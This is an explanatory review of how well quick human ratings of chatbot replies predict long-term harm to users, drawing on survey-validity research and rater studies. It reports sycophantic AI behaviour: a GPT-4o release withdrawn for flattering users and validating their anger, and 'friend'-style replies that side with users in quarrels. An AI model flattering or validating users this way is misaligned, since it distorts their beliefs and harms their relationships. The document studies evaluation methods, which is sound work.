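# How far one-shot ratings of chatbot transcripts predict harm in real use

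## What do one-shot ratings measure, and what would it mean for them to predict harm?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Companies and researchers often judge how good or safe a chatbot is by asking people to rate what it writes. A one-shot rating is a verdict someone gives within minutes of reading a reply or finishing a conversation. It is a first-party rating if the rater had the conversation, and a third-party rating if the rater only read the transcript.

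Harm can take much longer to appear than a one-shot rating takes to collect. People go back to the same chatbot for weeks or months, and their safety depends on what happens to their beliefs, relationships and health over that time. Developers seldom wait that long before a release, so they use the rating as a substitute for the long-term outcome. Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate outcome, and it is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome that matters.

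### The main rating formats

Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that her sister has forgotten her birthday for the second year in a row. Maya has decided to stop answering her sister's calls and asks if she is right to. One version of the chatbot replies that she has been patient long enough and owes her sister nothing. Another version replies that this must hurt and asks whether Maya knows what was going on in her sister's life that week.

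In a pairwise choice, Maya sees both replies side by side and picks one, and she may well pick the affirming one. The website Arena runs such contests and hides the chatbots' names until after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains how votes become a ranking. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a strength, θ, and puts the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B at e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB). Chatbots of equal strength have even odds, and if A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73 percent of the time. The ranking orders the chatbots by the strengths that best fit all the votes.

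Some pairwise studies use conversations longer than a single reply. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked with pairs drawn from 28 models on topics they chose. The median conversation lasted six turns, and the whole task took about 15 minutes. Participants sent each message to both models at once, which keeps the comparison fair but also means that neither model could steer the conversation alone. Such steering is one way harm might build up.

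When Maya uses a numerical scale, she rates one conversation by itself. Participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used five-point scales to say how far they agreed that they had enjoyed the conversation, that the chatbot was helpful, and that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Outsiders can use scales too. Raters in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored how safe or unsafe a reply was from a mental health perspective, from 1 to 10, and were instructed to look for encouragement of emotional dependence, among other things. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the same person sometimes chooses A over B and then gives B the higher number.

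A thumbs up or thumbs down is cruder. Maya sees only the affirming reply, not the alternative, and can press a button under it or press nothing. If she presses one, the company learns that something pleased or displeased her but has to guess what.

An expert safety rubric splits the verdict into separate scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), including how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. A psychiatrist reading Maya's exchange might give the affirming reply a 4 for severity, since nobody is in danger, and a 3 for likelihood, since she seems ready to act on it.

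The last format, the vignette, doesn't require a user who is actually in Maya's situation. A participant reads a description of the quarrel, imagines being in Maya's place, reads the chatbot's reply and says what they would do next. Researchers can put the same case to thousands of people this way, but none of those people has a real relationship at stake in the quarrel.

### What companies and researchers do with the ratings

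The most public use of one-shot ratings is to rank chatbots. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena had more than 10 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million from selling detailed analyses to AI developers and other companies. Developers also enter unreleased models under codenames, so votes can influence which version they release.

Developers also use ratings to train chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly with the preference model. Any error in what the ratings measure can therefore affect the preference model and, through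 it, the chatbot.

The third use of these ratings is as evidence of safety. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult mental health conversations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they tend to produce bad replies, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. More importantly here, the percentages reflect clinicians' judgments of the replies, and the clinicians could not observe how the replies would have affected users.

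### Preference and judged harm

How much someone likes a response and how dangerous it is are different questions, and a rating of one may be useless for judging the other. Some datasets record the two separately. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) drew on a widely used collection from the AI company Anthropic that has separate criteria for helpfulness and harmlessness, and gathered 2,100 new judgments on each. In many other ratings, including Arena votes and thumbs up or down, raters decide for themselves what counts.

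People find it easier to pick an overall winner than to judge safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked people to compare models, 10 percent of comparisons ended in a tie for overall winner, while 65 percent did on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The models may have been about equally safe, or conversations about sport and cooking may have given people no basis for judging safety. Either way, the clear overall preferences carried little information about safety.

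OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In simulated high-risk situations spanning several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with the notes and replies without them. That preference test alone would not have revealed the improvement in safety. But the two tests used different conversations, so they don't show whether users in a crisis would also be indifferent.

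One psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a perfectly "safe" reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. The user's dislike would reveal that failure, but a harm score might miss it, so judged harm is not simply the better measure.

Raters also give some kinds of harm more weight than others. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Signs of direct danger, such as self-harm or crime, raised the ratings. Signs of psychological or social harm went with lower ratings, other features being equal. People may judge a chatbot's replies differently from requests. But if they judge them the same way, third-party raters will tend to underrate the slow, personal harms that long use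 of a chatbot might bring.

A rating may also measure neither thing. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds: settled preferences, preferences that the rater forms on the spot, artifacts of how the question was asked, and answers from people who have no view but respond anyway. They expect clear differences in quality to produce real preferences, and value-laden questions, including those about harm, to produce more of the other kinds. When they dropped the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Agreement between different raters is a separate problem. Even perfectly consistent raters may mean different things by "helpful". Maya may mean that the chatbot comforted her, while a stranger may mean that it gave sound advice.

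### The harms that a rating would have to predict

Three of the five kinds of harm that matter here are false belief, worse treatment of other people, and dependence. In the first, a user becomes more confident of something untrue, such as a wrong dose or the idea that a sister's lapse was deliberate. In the second, a user treats someone worse, as when Maya cuts her sister off or refuses to apologize for something she did wrong. In the third, a user relies on the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or their own well-being. All three can develop while the user feels content, which is a reason to doubt that satisfaction would reveal them.

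Worsened mental health means more depression, anxiety or loneliness, usually measured by a standard questionnaire. Severe crises, meaning psychosis, mania, suicide or violence, are rare. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from people who knew them. The questions covered isolation, self-harm and harm to others. Such reports show what can accompany chatbot use, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many similar users had nothing to report.

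OpenAI estimated in 2025 that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. A rate of 0.07 percent means 70,000 such users among 100 million, but on average fewer than one in a rating study of 500 ordinary users. OpenAI warned that its detection methods produce false positives and that the estimates could change materially.

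None of those figures measures harm caused by a chatbot, since someone may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in despair. A chatbot harms a person if they fare worse with it than they would have without it. The effect on person *i* is Yᵢ(with the chatbot) − Yᵢ(without it), where Y is an outcome such as a loneliness score. Suppose Maya's loneliness falls from 60 to 55 over a month with the chatbot, but would have fallen to 45 without it because she would have called her sister. The chatbot has harmed her by 10 points even though she feels better. Another user whose loneliness rises from 60 to 65 has benefited if it would otherwise have reached 75.

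Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the chatbot, so researchers randomly assign people to one condition or the other and compare the average outcomes. They also have to choose what people in the group without the chatbot do instead, since using it might be worse for someone than talking to a good friend but better than spending the evening alone. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) add in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a change in a person doesn't by itself prove harm, because advice is supposed to change people. An assessment, they argue, has to name the adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the chatbot.

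A person who rates a transcript doesn't see what happens afterwards. Even when raters choose between two replies, they compare only the replies, not what happens after each. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave the example of a reply that tells someone they are doing fine, which might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

### Four levels of prediction

Whether ratings predict harm depends on how much we require of a prediction. The weakest requirement is that ratings get the direction right, meaning that the version of Maya's chatbot that raters judge more harmful leaves people worse off than the other version. A coin toss would be right half the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence. But a developer choosing between two versions on a single outcome only needs to know the direction.

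Correctly ranking a whole set of chatbots from least to most harmful is harder. Five chatbots, for example, can be ranked in 120 ways. A ranking also doesn't show how much the chatbots differ, and the worst of the five may be only trivially worse than the best.

Anyone who wants to weigh a harm against a benefit, or decide whether a safeguard is worth using, needs to predict the size of the harm. A rating does this if, for example, each extra point on a harm scale goes with a known rise in loneliness after a month.

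The most demanding level is to predict which individuals come to harm. Averages can hide these people. The average effect would be zero if a chatbot did nothing, but also if it helped half its users and hurt the other half equally. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A transcript seldom contains enough information for a rater to tell such people apart. Another of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people.

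A format may reach different levels for different harms. Clinicians might accurately rank chatbots on how they handle talk of suicide but be unable to tell which ones slowly displace friendships.

### What each kind of evidence can show

To check a rating against harm, researchers need some other record of what happened to people, and every available record has gaps.

| Evidence | What it observes | What it misses |
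|---|---|---|
| Transcript rating | A reader's verdict on a reply or conversation | The user's circumstances and everything that happens afterward |
| Vignette study | What people say they would think or do in a described case | What they do when the case is their own |
| Single live chat | Users' reactions, and their beliefs or intentions just afterward | Whether the change lasts; the effects of habit |
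| Weeks-long randomized trial | Differences in outcomes between groups with different chatbots, or none | Rare crises; slower effects; people who would never enroll |
| Field logs (records of real conversations) | What users and chatbots write in ordinary use, including rare events | Life outside the chat; what would have happened otherwise |
| Longitudinal panel (repeated surveys of the same people) | Changes in use and well-being over months | Whether the chatbot caused them; usually the conversations too |
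| A/B test (random assignment of real users to two product versions) | Differences in whatever the company records | Outcomes that it does not record; life without the chatbot |

The A/B test looks strongest because it combines random assignment with real use, but its value depends on what the company measures. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's small tests before a release tracked thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. The first two are one-shot ratings, and the third measures how much people use the product but not whether it does them good. In April 2025, such a test indicated that users liked a new version of GPT-4o. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

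## When do stated preferences match behaviour outside AI?

Political scientists, economists and psychologists have long compared stated preferences, or what people say they want or would do, with choices that have real consequences. Their results are most relevant to vignettes, but also apply to ratings of liking, which developers treat as a sign of what people will choose to use. The results are less relevant to ratings of harm, because a rater who calls a reply dangerous is predicting how it will affect another person.

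### Swiss votes and German job applications

The strongest evidence that imagined choices can match real ones comes from Swiss citizenship referendums. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let voters decide whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then voted on each one by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used the results to work out how much each characteristic of an applicant had mattered. Country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had a rejection rate about 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

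In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Their main comparison used people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Respondents judged invented applicants who varied at random in seven characteristics, such as age, education and years in Switzerland. These closely matched the characteristics on the leaflets. If the survey worked, each characteristic would shift people's answers by as much as it had shifted the votes. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five survey formats, and later tried one of these formats on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

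| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table; accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in short paragraphs; accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table; must pick one | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant in a short paragraph; accept or reject | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table; accept or reject | 5 | 19 |
| Two applicants in a table; must pick one (university sample) | 7 | 28 |

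The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, yet among the main respondents it had the most estimates that clearly differed from the votes (9 out of 21). It showed no detectable penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people weren't paying much attention. Of those who read single paragraphs, 72 percent accepted every applicant they saw, so no characteristic could affect their answers. Among those who saw pairs in a table, 56 percent accepted everyone.

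This is a reason to show people two chatbot replies instead of one. But the best format let respondents accept or reject both applicants. Asking people to choose between two replies is closer to the version that made respondents pick one applicant, and that version greatly exaggerated the advantage of having been born in Switzerland.

Even the best format implied that voters would reject 21 percent of the real applicants, when they actually rejected 37 percent. Surveys can therefore identify what sways people without accurately predicting how many will act. A vignette about a flattering chatbot, for example, might correctly show that flattery makes people less willing to apologize but give a wrong estimate of how many would refuse.

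The Swiss setting favoured a match in several ways. The leaflet contained nearly everything that voters knew about an applicant, so a survey could reproduce the basis of the decision. The act was also much the same, since accepting a stranger on paper takes little more effort in a polling booth than on a screen. Most importantly, the respondents had made such decisions before. The university sample was not restricted to people with that experience, and its members did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants at all. The awkwardness of admitting to discrimination and the gap of more than ten years between the votes and the survey both worked against a match, so the result is more impressive than it would be for an uncontroversial choice made the same week.

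In a similar test in Germany, employers' survey answers did not match their behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to employers who were advertising apprenticeships, and recorded which applications led to an invitation to the next stage. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take part in a survey, without revealing that the earlier applicant had been fictitious. The 480 employers who completed it each saw eight applicants, with cover letters, résumés and school certificates much like the earlier ones, and said which they would invite.

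In real hiring, applicants with Turkish names received invitations 7 percentage points less often than applicants with German names. In the survey, the difference was 0.1 points. Embarrassment might explain this, but the survey also failed to match real hiring on education, which recruiters can consider without embarrassment. Applicants who had dropped out of college did 5 points worse in the survey than those who had never gone, but slightly better in real hiring, by a margin that could be chance.

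Forster and Neugebauer tested whether the results of the two experiments matched among employers who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers, those who took longer over the survey, or those who alone decided whom to hire. They also compared the experiments using only employers who had taken part in both. The results did not match in any of these comparisons.

This time the overall rates were close, with employers inviting 54 percent of applicants in real life and 59 percent in the survey, although the survey included a wider mix of candidates. The Swiss respondents' answers matched real behaviour on which factors mattered but not on the overall level, while for the German recruiters it was nearly the reverse. A researcher who had only the survey couldn't have known which part of the results to trust.

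Both studies compared averages, whereas Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, checked whether a person's answer predicts what that person does. In 2022 they asked people in Hungary how willing they would be, from 0 to 10, to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later they made a real request to 769 of the same people. Of these, 62 percent consented, but only 21 percent downloaded their data from Facebook and Google, uploaded it and filled in a long questionnaire, as the request required.

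People who said they were more willing to donate their data were more likely to do so. About 35 percent of those who had answered 10 donated, compared with about 8 percent of those who had answered 0. But this means that nearly two in three people who answered 10 did not donate. Openness to experience, a personality trait, was associated with willingness but not with donating, whereas education was associated with donating but not with willingness. Kmetty and Stefkovics suspect that education partly reflected the technical skill needed to donate, which answering the survey question did not require.

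### What people say they would pay

Economists measure the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, which they call hypothetical bias. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) gathered 28 studies that had asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of the hypothetical to the actual value was 1.35. In a typical case, people who would actually pay $10 said they would pay $13.50. The mean ratio was much higher, at 2.60, because a few studies found very large gaps. The ratios ranged from 25 down to 0.76, where people paid more than they had said they would.

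Later reviews cover more studies, many of which appear in more than one review. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covers 131 studies, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports that the overall gap was almost twofold. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) reports a median ratio of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11 in 462 comparisons.

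*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) covers 159 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments. Only 23 percent concern health, which might seem closer to the harms at issue with chatbots than the other subjects, which range from conservation to art prints. Where studies reported average payments, the hypothetical figure was on average 3.2 times the real one, or 1.79 times when the reviewers gave more weight to the more precise studies. Kanya and colleagues warn that many studies changed more than the stakes between the hypothetical and the real question, so part of the gap may have other causes.

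The skew matters more than the typical ratio. If people always overstated by 35 percent, the error would be easy to correct and wouldn't change how products rank. But suppose people say they would pay $30 for one product and $20 for another. If they overstate the first by a factor of 2.6 and state the second accurately, they will really pay about $11.50 and $20, and the ranking reverses. Such reversals may not be common. In an earlier comparison cited by Murphy and colleagues, Carson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between survey values and values inferred from market behaviour.

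Researchers can reduce the bias. According to Crane, warning people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate reduced the gap by 41 percent, stressing that their answers would have consequences reduced it by 95 percent, and asking how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99 percent. Penn and Hu (2023) found in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* that the last method can also overcorrect. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 in comparisons that used a correction of this kind and 1.58 in those that didn't.

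Chatbot researchers could borrow all three techniques, but not the benchmark economists use to check them. Economists know that a correction works because they can observe what people actually pay. Calibrating a harm rating in the same way would require measuring the harm first.

### From intention to action

Vignettes often end by asking people what they intend to do. Strengthening people's intentions does change their behaviour, but by less. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the experiments moved intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ) and behaviour by 0.36, according to the summary in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025).

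Some of that 0.36 probably didn't come from intentions. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that changed intentions by only 0.07, and found that behaviour still changed by 0.20. For instance, an intervention may make people more confident that they can do something without making them more determined to do it.

Later reviews found both smaller and larger effects. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. Behaviour changed between a third and two-thirds as much as intentions did. If a conversation with a chatbot lowered people's intention to apologize by 0.6 standard deviations, actual apologies would fall by 0.2 to 0.4 in the same proportions. This is only a rough estimate, because the reviews mostly concern health,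 and an apology is a single act that depends on another person.

Individual behaviour is even harder to predict. Across 465 studies that measured intentions first and behaviour later, Conner and Norman report an average correlation of 0.42, so intentions account for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation falls to 0.22 after controlling for past behaviour, which suggests that intentions predict behaviour partly because people plan to do what they already do.

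In one finding from this literature, people's views of how pleasant an activity is correlate with doing it at 0.30, while their views of how healthy or worthwhile it is correlate at only 0.19. The same may hold for chatbots. If so, people who say they enjoy a chatbot will tend to keep using it, whether or not they think it is good for them. Enjoyment ratings could then predict use fairly well but harm poorly.

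### Two studies of preferences and AI

Two studies from 2026 used stated preferences with AI. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 US adults made 13 choices between pairs of gambles, such as a sure payment or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions explaining their preferences to an AI system that would choose for them, and later made 13 more choices. The researchers gave one copy of the AI model Claude a person's earlier choices and another copy the person's written instructions, and had each predict the later choices.

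The copy of Claude that had the person's earlier choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the copy that had the person's instructions and 65 percent for Claude with no information about the person. So the instructions helped, but the choices helped more, and as few as two choices could work as well as the instructions. The instructions fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's choices, they worked about as well as the choices.

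People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56 percent handed their decisions to the copy that predicted them better, which is not clearly better than chance. These were favourable conditions, because the later gambles closely resembled the earlier ones, both involved real money, and the experiment took about half an hour.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) asked whether people reward the qualities they say they want. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which participants first scored how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on, and then rated several models' responses to the same message. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

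On average, people who put more weight on a quality did not give higher ratings to responses with more of the textual features the researchers had chosen to represent it. They did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, but their stated priorities were of little use in predicting specific ratings. A general predictive model that ignored individual differences ranked two responses correctly 65.8 percent of the time, and adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve it.

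Of the features Chen and colleagues measured, response length had the strongest association with ratings, even though their questionnaire had no question about it. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100. Cautious phrases made almost no difference to ratings, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80 out of 100. Participants may still have cared about safety, because they didn't see responses with more cautious phrases as safer.

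Neither study tests whether a rating predicts a person's welfare. In PRISM, stated priorities failed to predict one-shot ratings, which were the study's measure of behaviour.

### Five conditions that favour a match

Stated preferences seem to match behaviour better when the choice and the stakes are the same in both cases, the situation is familiar, there is little temptation to act otherwise, and the delay is short. None of these studies varied all five conditions at once, so this list comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. A typical transcript rating by a paid stranger meets most of these conditions poorly.

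The Swiss surveys asked people to make the same choice that voters had made. Voting is well suited to this. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior* reports a correlation of 0.81 between intended and actual votes in a pretest. The Hungarian survey asked for a number on a scale, while the later request was for an afternoon's chore. Scoring Maya's transcript is even further from the behaviour of interest, because Maya has to decide whether to call her sister and whether to open the chatbot again tomorrow, and the rater decides neither. Picking the better of two replies is closer to a real decision about which product to use, but it doesn't involve deciding what to do with the advice.

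Payment studies give strong evidence that stakes matter, since the gap between what people said they would pay and what they paid nearly closed when researchers convinced them that their answers would have consequences. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that the time or effort a decision takes may also explain why vignettes fail for hiring, where each invitation takes up a company's time, and that vignettes may work better for easy decisions such as forwarding an email. Maya could lose her sister over their quarrel, which wouldn't affect a stranger who rates her transcript. But even Maya risks nothing by pressing a thumbs up.

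The evidence on temptation is thinner. Conner and Norman report that in six of nine tests, intentions to exercise predicted behaviour less well when exercise conflicted with people's other goals. They also report that attempts to get people to do more of something, such as exercise, changed behaviour more than attempts to get them to do less of something, such as snacking. Using a chatbot less is a goal of the second kind. Maya might sincerely say in the morning that she prefers a chatbot that challenges her, but when she is angry at midnight, choose one that takes her side. A paid rater reading the transcript calmly doesn't face that temptation.

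A short delay helps mainly because it gives people less time to change. The Swiss surveys succeeded across a decade in which attitudes to immigration stayed fairly stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions were not. Chatbots pose a special difficulty because talking to one every night may change what someone wants. Even an accurate report of what Maya prefers today could therefore be out of date in a month.

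The German recruiters misjudged decisions they make for a living, so familiarity isn't enough. But without it, people may have little to base an answer on. Maya knows her sister and how the quarrel feels, but if she is new to chatbots, she can't know what months of confiding in one would be like. The stranger who rates her transcript may lack both kinds of experience.

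## Do people who read a transcript see what the user experienced?

A user knows how a chatbot's reply made them feel, but someone who only reads the transcript has to guess. Researchers often rely on such readers anyway, because paying people to read old conversations costs less than arranging new ones. To find out how much readers miss, researchers can ask the user and a reader to rate the same conversation and then compare their ratings.

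Such a comparison shows whether readers can recover the user's opinion, not whether they can recognize harm.

### Rating the same conversation from inside and outside

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) ran an early direct test with chatbots in *Online vs Offline*. They started with 1,920 short conversations in which people had acted out an assigned emotional situation with one of four chatbots. The participants had then rated the conversation as a whole and qualities of the chatbot such as empathy, politeness and likability. Svikhnushina and Pu paid three other people to read each conversation and answer the same questions.

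The readers hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, even though the researchers had rejected a quarter of the submissions for signs of carelessness.

The readers also didn't agree much with the participants. For individual conversations, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.32, so either set accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the other. Participants gave different ratings in happy and unhappy situations, but the readers' scores showed no detectable difference.

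The gap between readers and users might be wider when people talk about their own lives, since someone who is only pretending to be sad has no real sadness for a reader to miss. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people talked with newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, about either an emotional experience of their own or a factual topic such as the piano. Three readers then rated each conversation as if they were the user. Their average score for how much they liked the conversation correlated with the user's own score at 0.35 for factual conversations and 0.14 for emotional ones. The 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Feelings may well be harder to read than reactions to facts, but about 50 conversations of each kind are too few to confirm it.

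One of these conversations suggests that readers can miss the effort a user makes to adapt to a chatbot. A user discussing tax returns gradually loosened up to match the chatbot, which was chattier. Readers rated the similarity of the two styles 4.33 out of 5 on average, but the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suspect that the user noticed having to adjust.

Readers have similar trouble with emotions in other kinds of writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then asked strangers to label the same posts. Averaged across emotions, strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found 29 percent of the cases that writers had reported. Strangers who differed in at least two of these ways found 24 percent. AI models found 50 percent, and their labels were right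 about as often as the strangers' labels.

The AI models' success suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. In Svikhnushina and Pu's data too, GPT-4's ratings matched the participants' better than the human readers' did, with a correlation of 0.58 for individual conversations. The transcripts must therefore have contained clues that the paid readers didn't use. However, GPT-4 had an advantage because the researchers had designed its detailed instructions to approximate users' ratings.

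An AI model's ratings of a conversation don't always match the user's. In *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026), an AI system interviewed people to help them write reviews and predicted the accompanying ratings. Its predictions were closer to strangers' ratings than to those of the people it had interviewed. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), an AI model rated how much empathy an exercise-coaching chatbot expressed. The detectable correlations between these ratings and users' own reports of the chatbot's usefulness, their confidence or their intention to follow its advice were only 0.14 to 0.25. But the model may have rated empathy correctly, since a chatbot can be useful without being empathetic.

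### Comparing chatbots instead of conversations

Readers and participants agreed much more closely about whole chatbots than about single conversations. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each chatbot, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.32 to 0.97.

Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each score equals the chatbot's true average plus an independent error, typically about 1 point. The average of *n* scores then has a typical error of about 1/√*n* points, which is 0.1 for 100 scores and less than 0.05 for the roughly 480 conversations people had with each chatbot. A half-point difference between two chatbots would be hard to detect from one score each but obvious from the averages.

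Only errors that differ between readers cancel out in this way. If nearly all readers find flattery charming, adding more readers will not remove a flattering chatbot's advantage.

The 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four chatbots. It is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and one very bad chatbot can produce a high value almost by itself. Suppose users give four chatbots average scores of 1.0, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8, and readers give the same chatbots 1.2, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3. The Pearson correlation is 0.97 because both groups score the first chatbot much lower than the rest, even though the readers rank the other three in reverse order. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, is 0.2.

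In the real data, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Readers can probably identify a chatbot that users clearly dislike. But developers often need to choose between two good versions of the same model, and this study gives them little reason to trust readers with that choice.

### What users miss and readers don't know

Sometimes a trained reader notices something important that the user might not. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once in its default style, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend and therapist versions both offered more comfort than the default. But the friend version was also more likely to agree with the poster's view of what had happened and who had behaved badly, while the therapist version was more likely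 to suggest another way of seeing it.

By majority vote, readers without clinical training found this agreement in only 60 percent of the replies where two clinically trained raters had both found it. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. They tended to miss the kind of agreement in the reply that tells Maya she owes her sister nothing, and Maya might miss it too. Such replies plausibly make quarrels worse, but this is unproven because Chi and colleagues didn't follow the people who wrote the posts.

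Even a trained reader usually doesn't know who the user is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters for advice about health and money. They collected answers from three leading chatbots and had another AI model, OpenAI's o3, score each answer's safety from 1 to 7. It scored each answer once for a generic user and again for specific users whom professionals had invented, with details such as their income, debts and health.

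When readers knew about the user, their scores for identical answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable users, but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the least vulnerable. Readers who know nothing about the user judge the answer for an average person, so they overrate its safety most for the people most at risk.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve this problem themselves by mentioning their circumstances when they ask for advice. They added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing facts that users said they would be likely to mention or that professionals considered most relevant. The two lists were much alike. The most vulnerable users then got better answers, with safety scores of almost 4, but these were still about a point lower than the scores from the evaluator that hadn't seen the full profile.

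All these scores came from an AI model, o3, and the researchers didn't check them against experts' judgments or real outcomes. Perhaps o3 gives lower scores whenever it reads that someone is poor and isolated, regardless of the advice. The study shows that context changes the scores, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

### When readers agree with each other

When readers disagree about what a user experienced, they can't all be right, so researchers often check agreement first. How much readers agree seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had about five people read each of 200 conversations in which one person, standing in for a chatbot, recommended films to another. The readers rated 18 qualities from the point of view of the person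 looking for a film.

Müller and colleagues estimated the reliability of these ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between conversations. The reliability of a single reader's ratings was 0.30 for satisfaction and for the accuracy of the recommendations, but only 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. These estimates may be too high, since they were zero for nearly every quality under a simpler model that didn't account for some readers being stricter than others.

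Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system also rose and fell together. Readers seem to have formed one general impression that influenced many of their answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. Separate questions about trust and satisfaction may therefore provide less information than they appear to.

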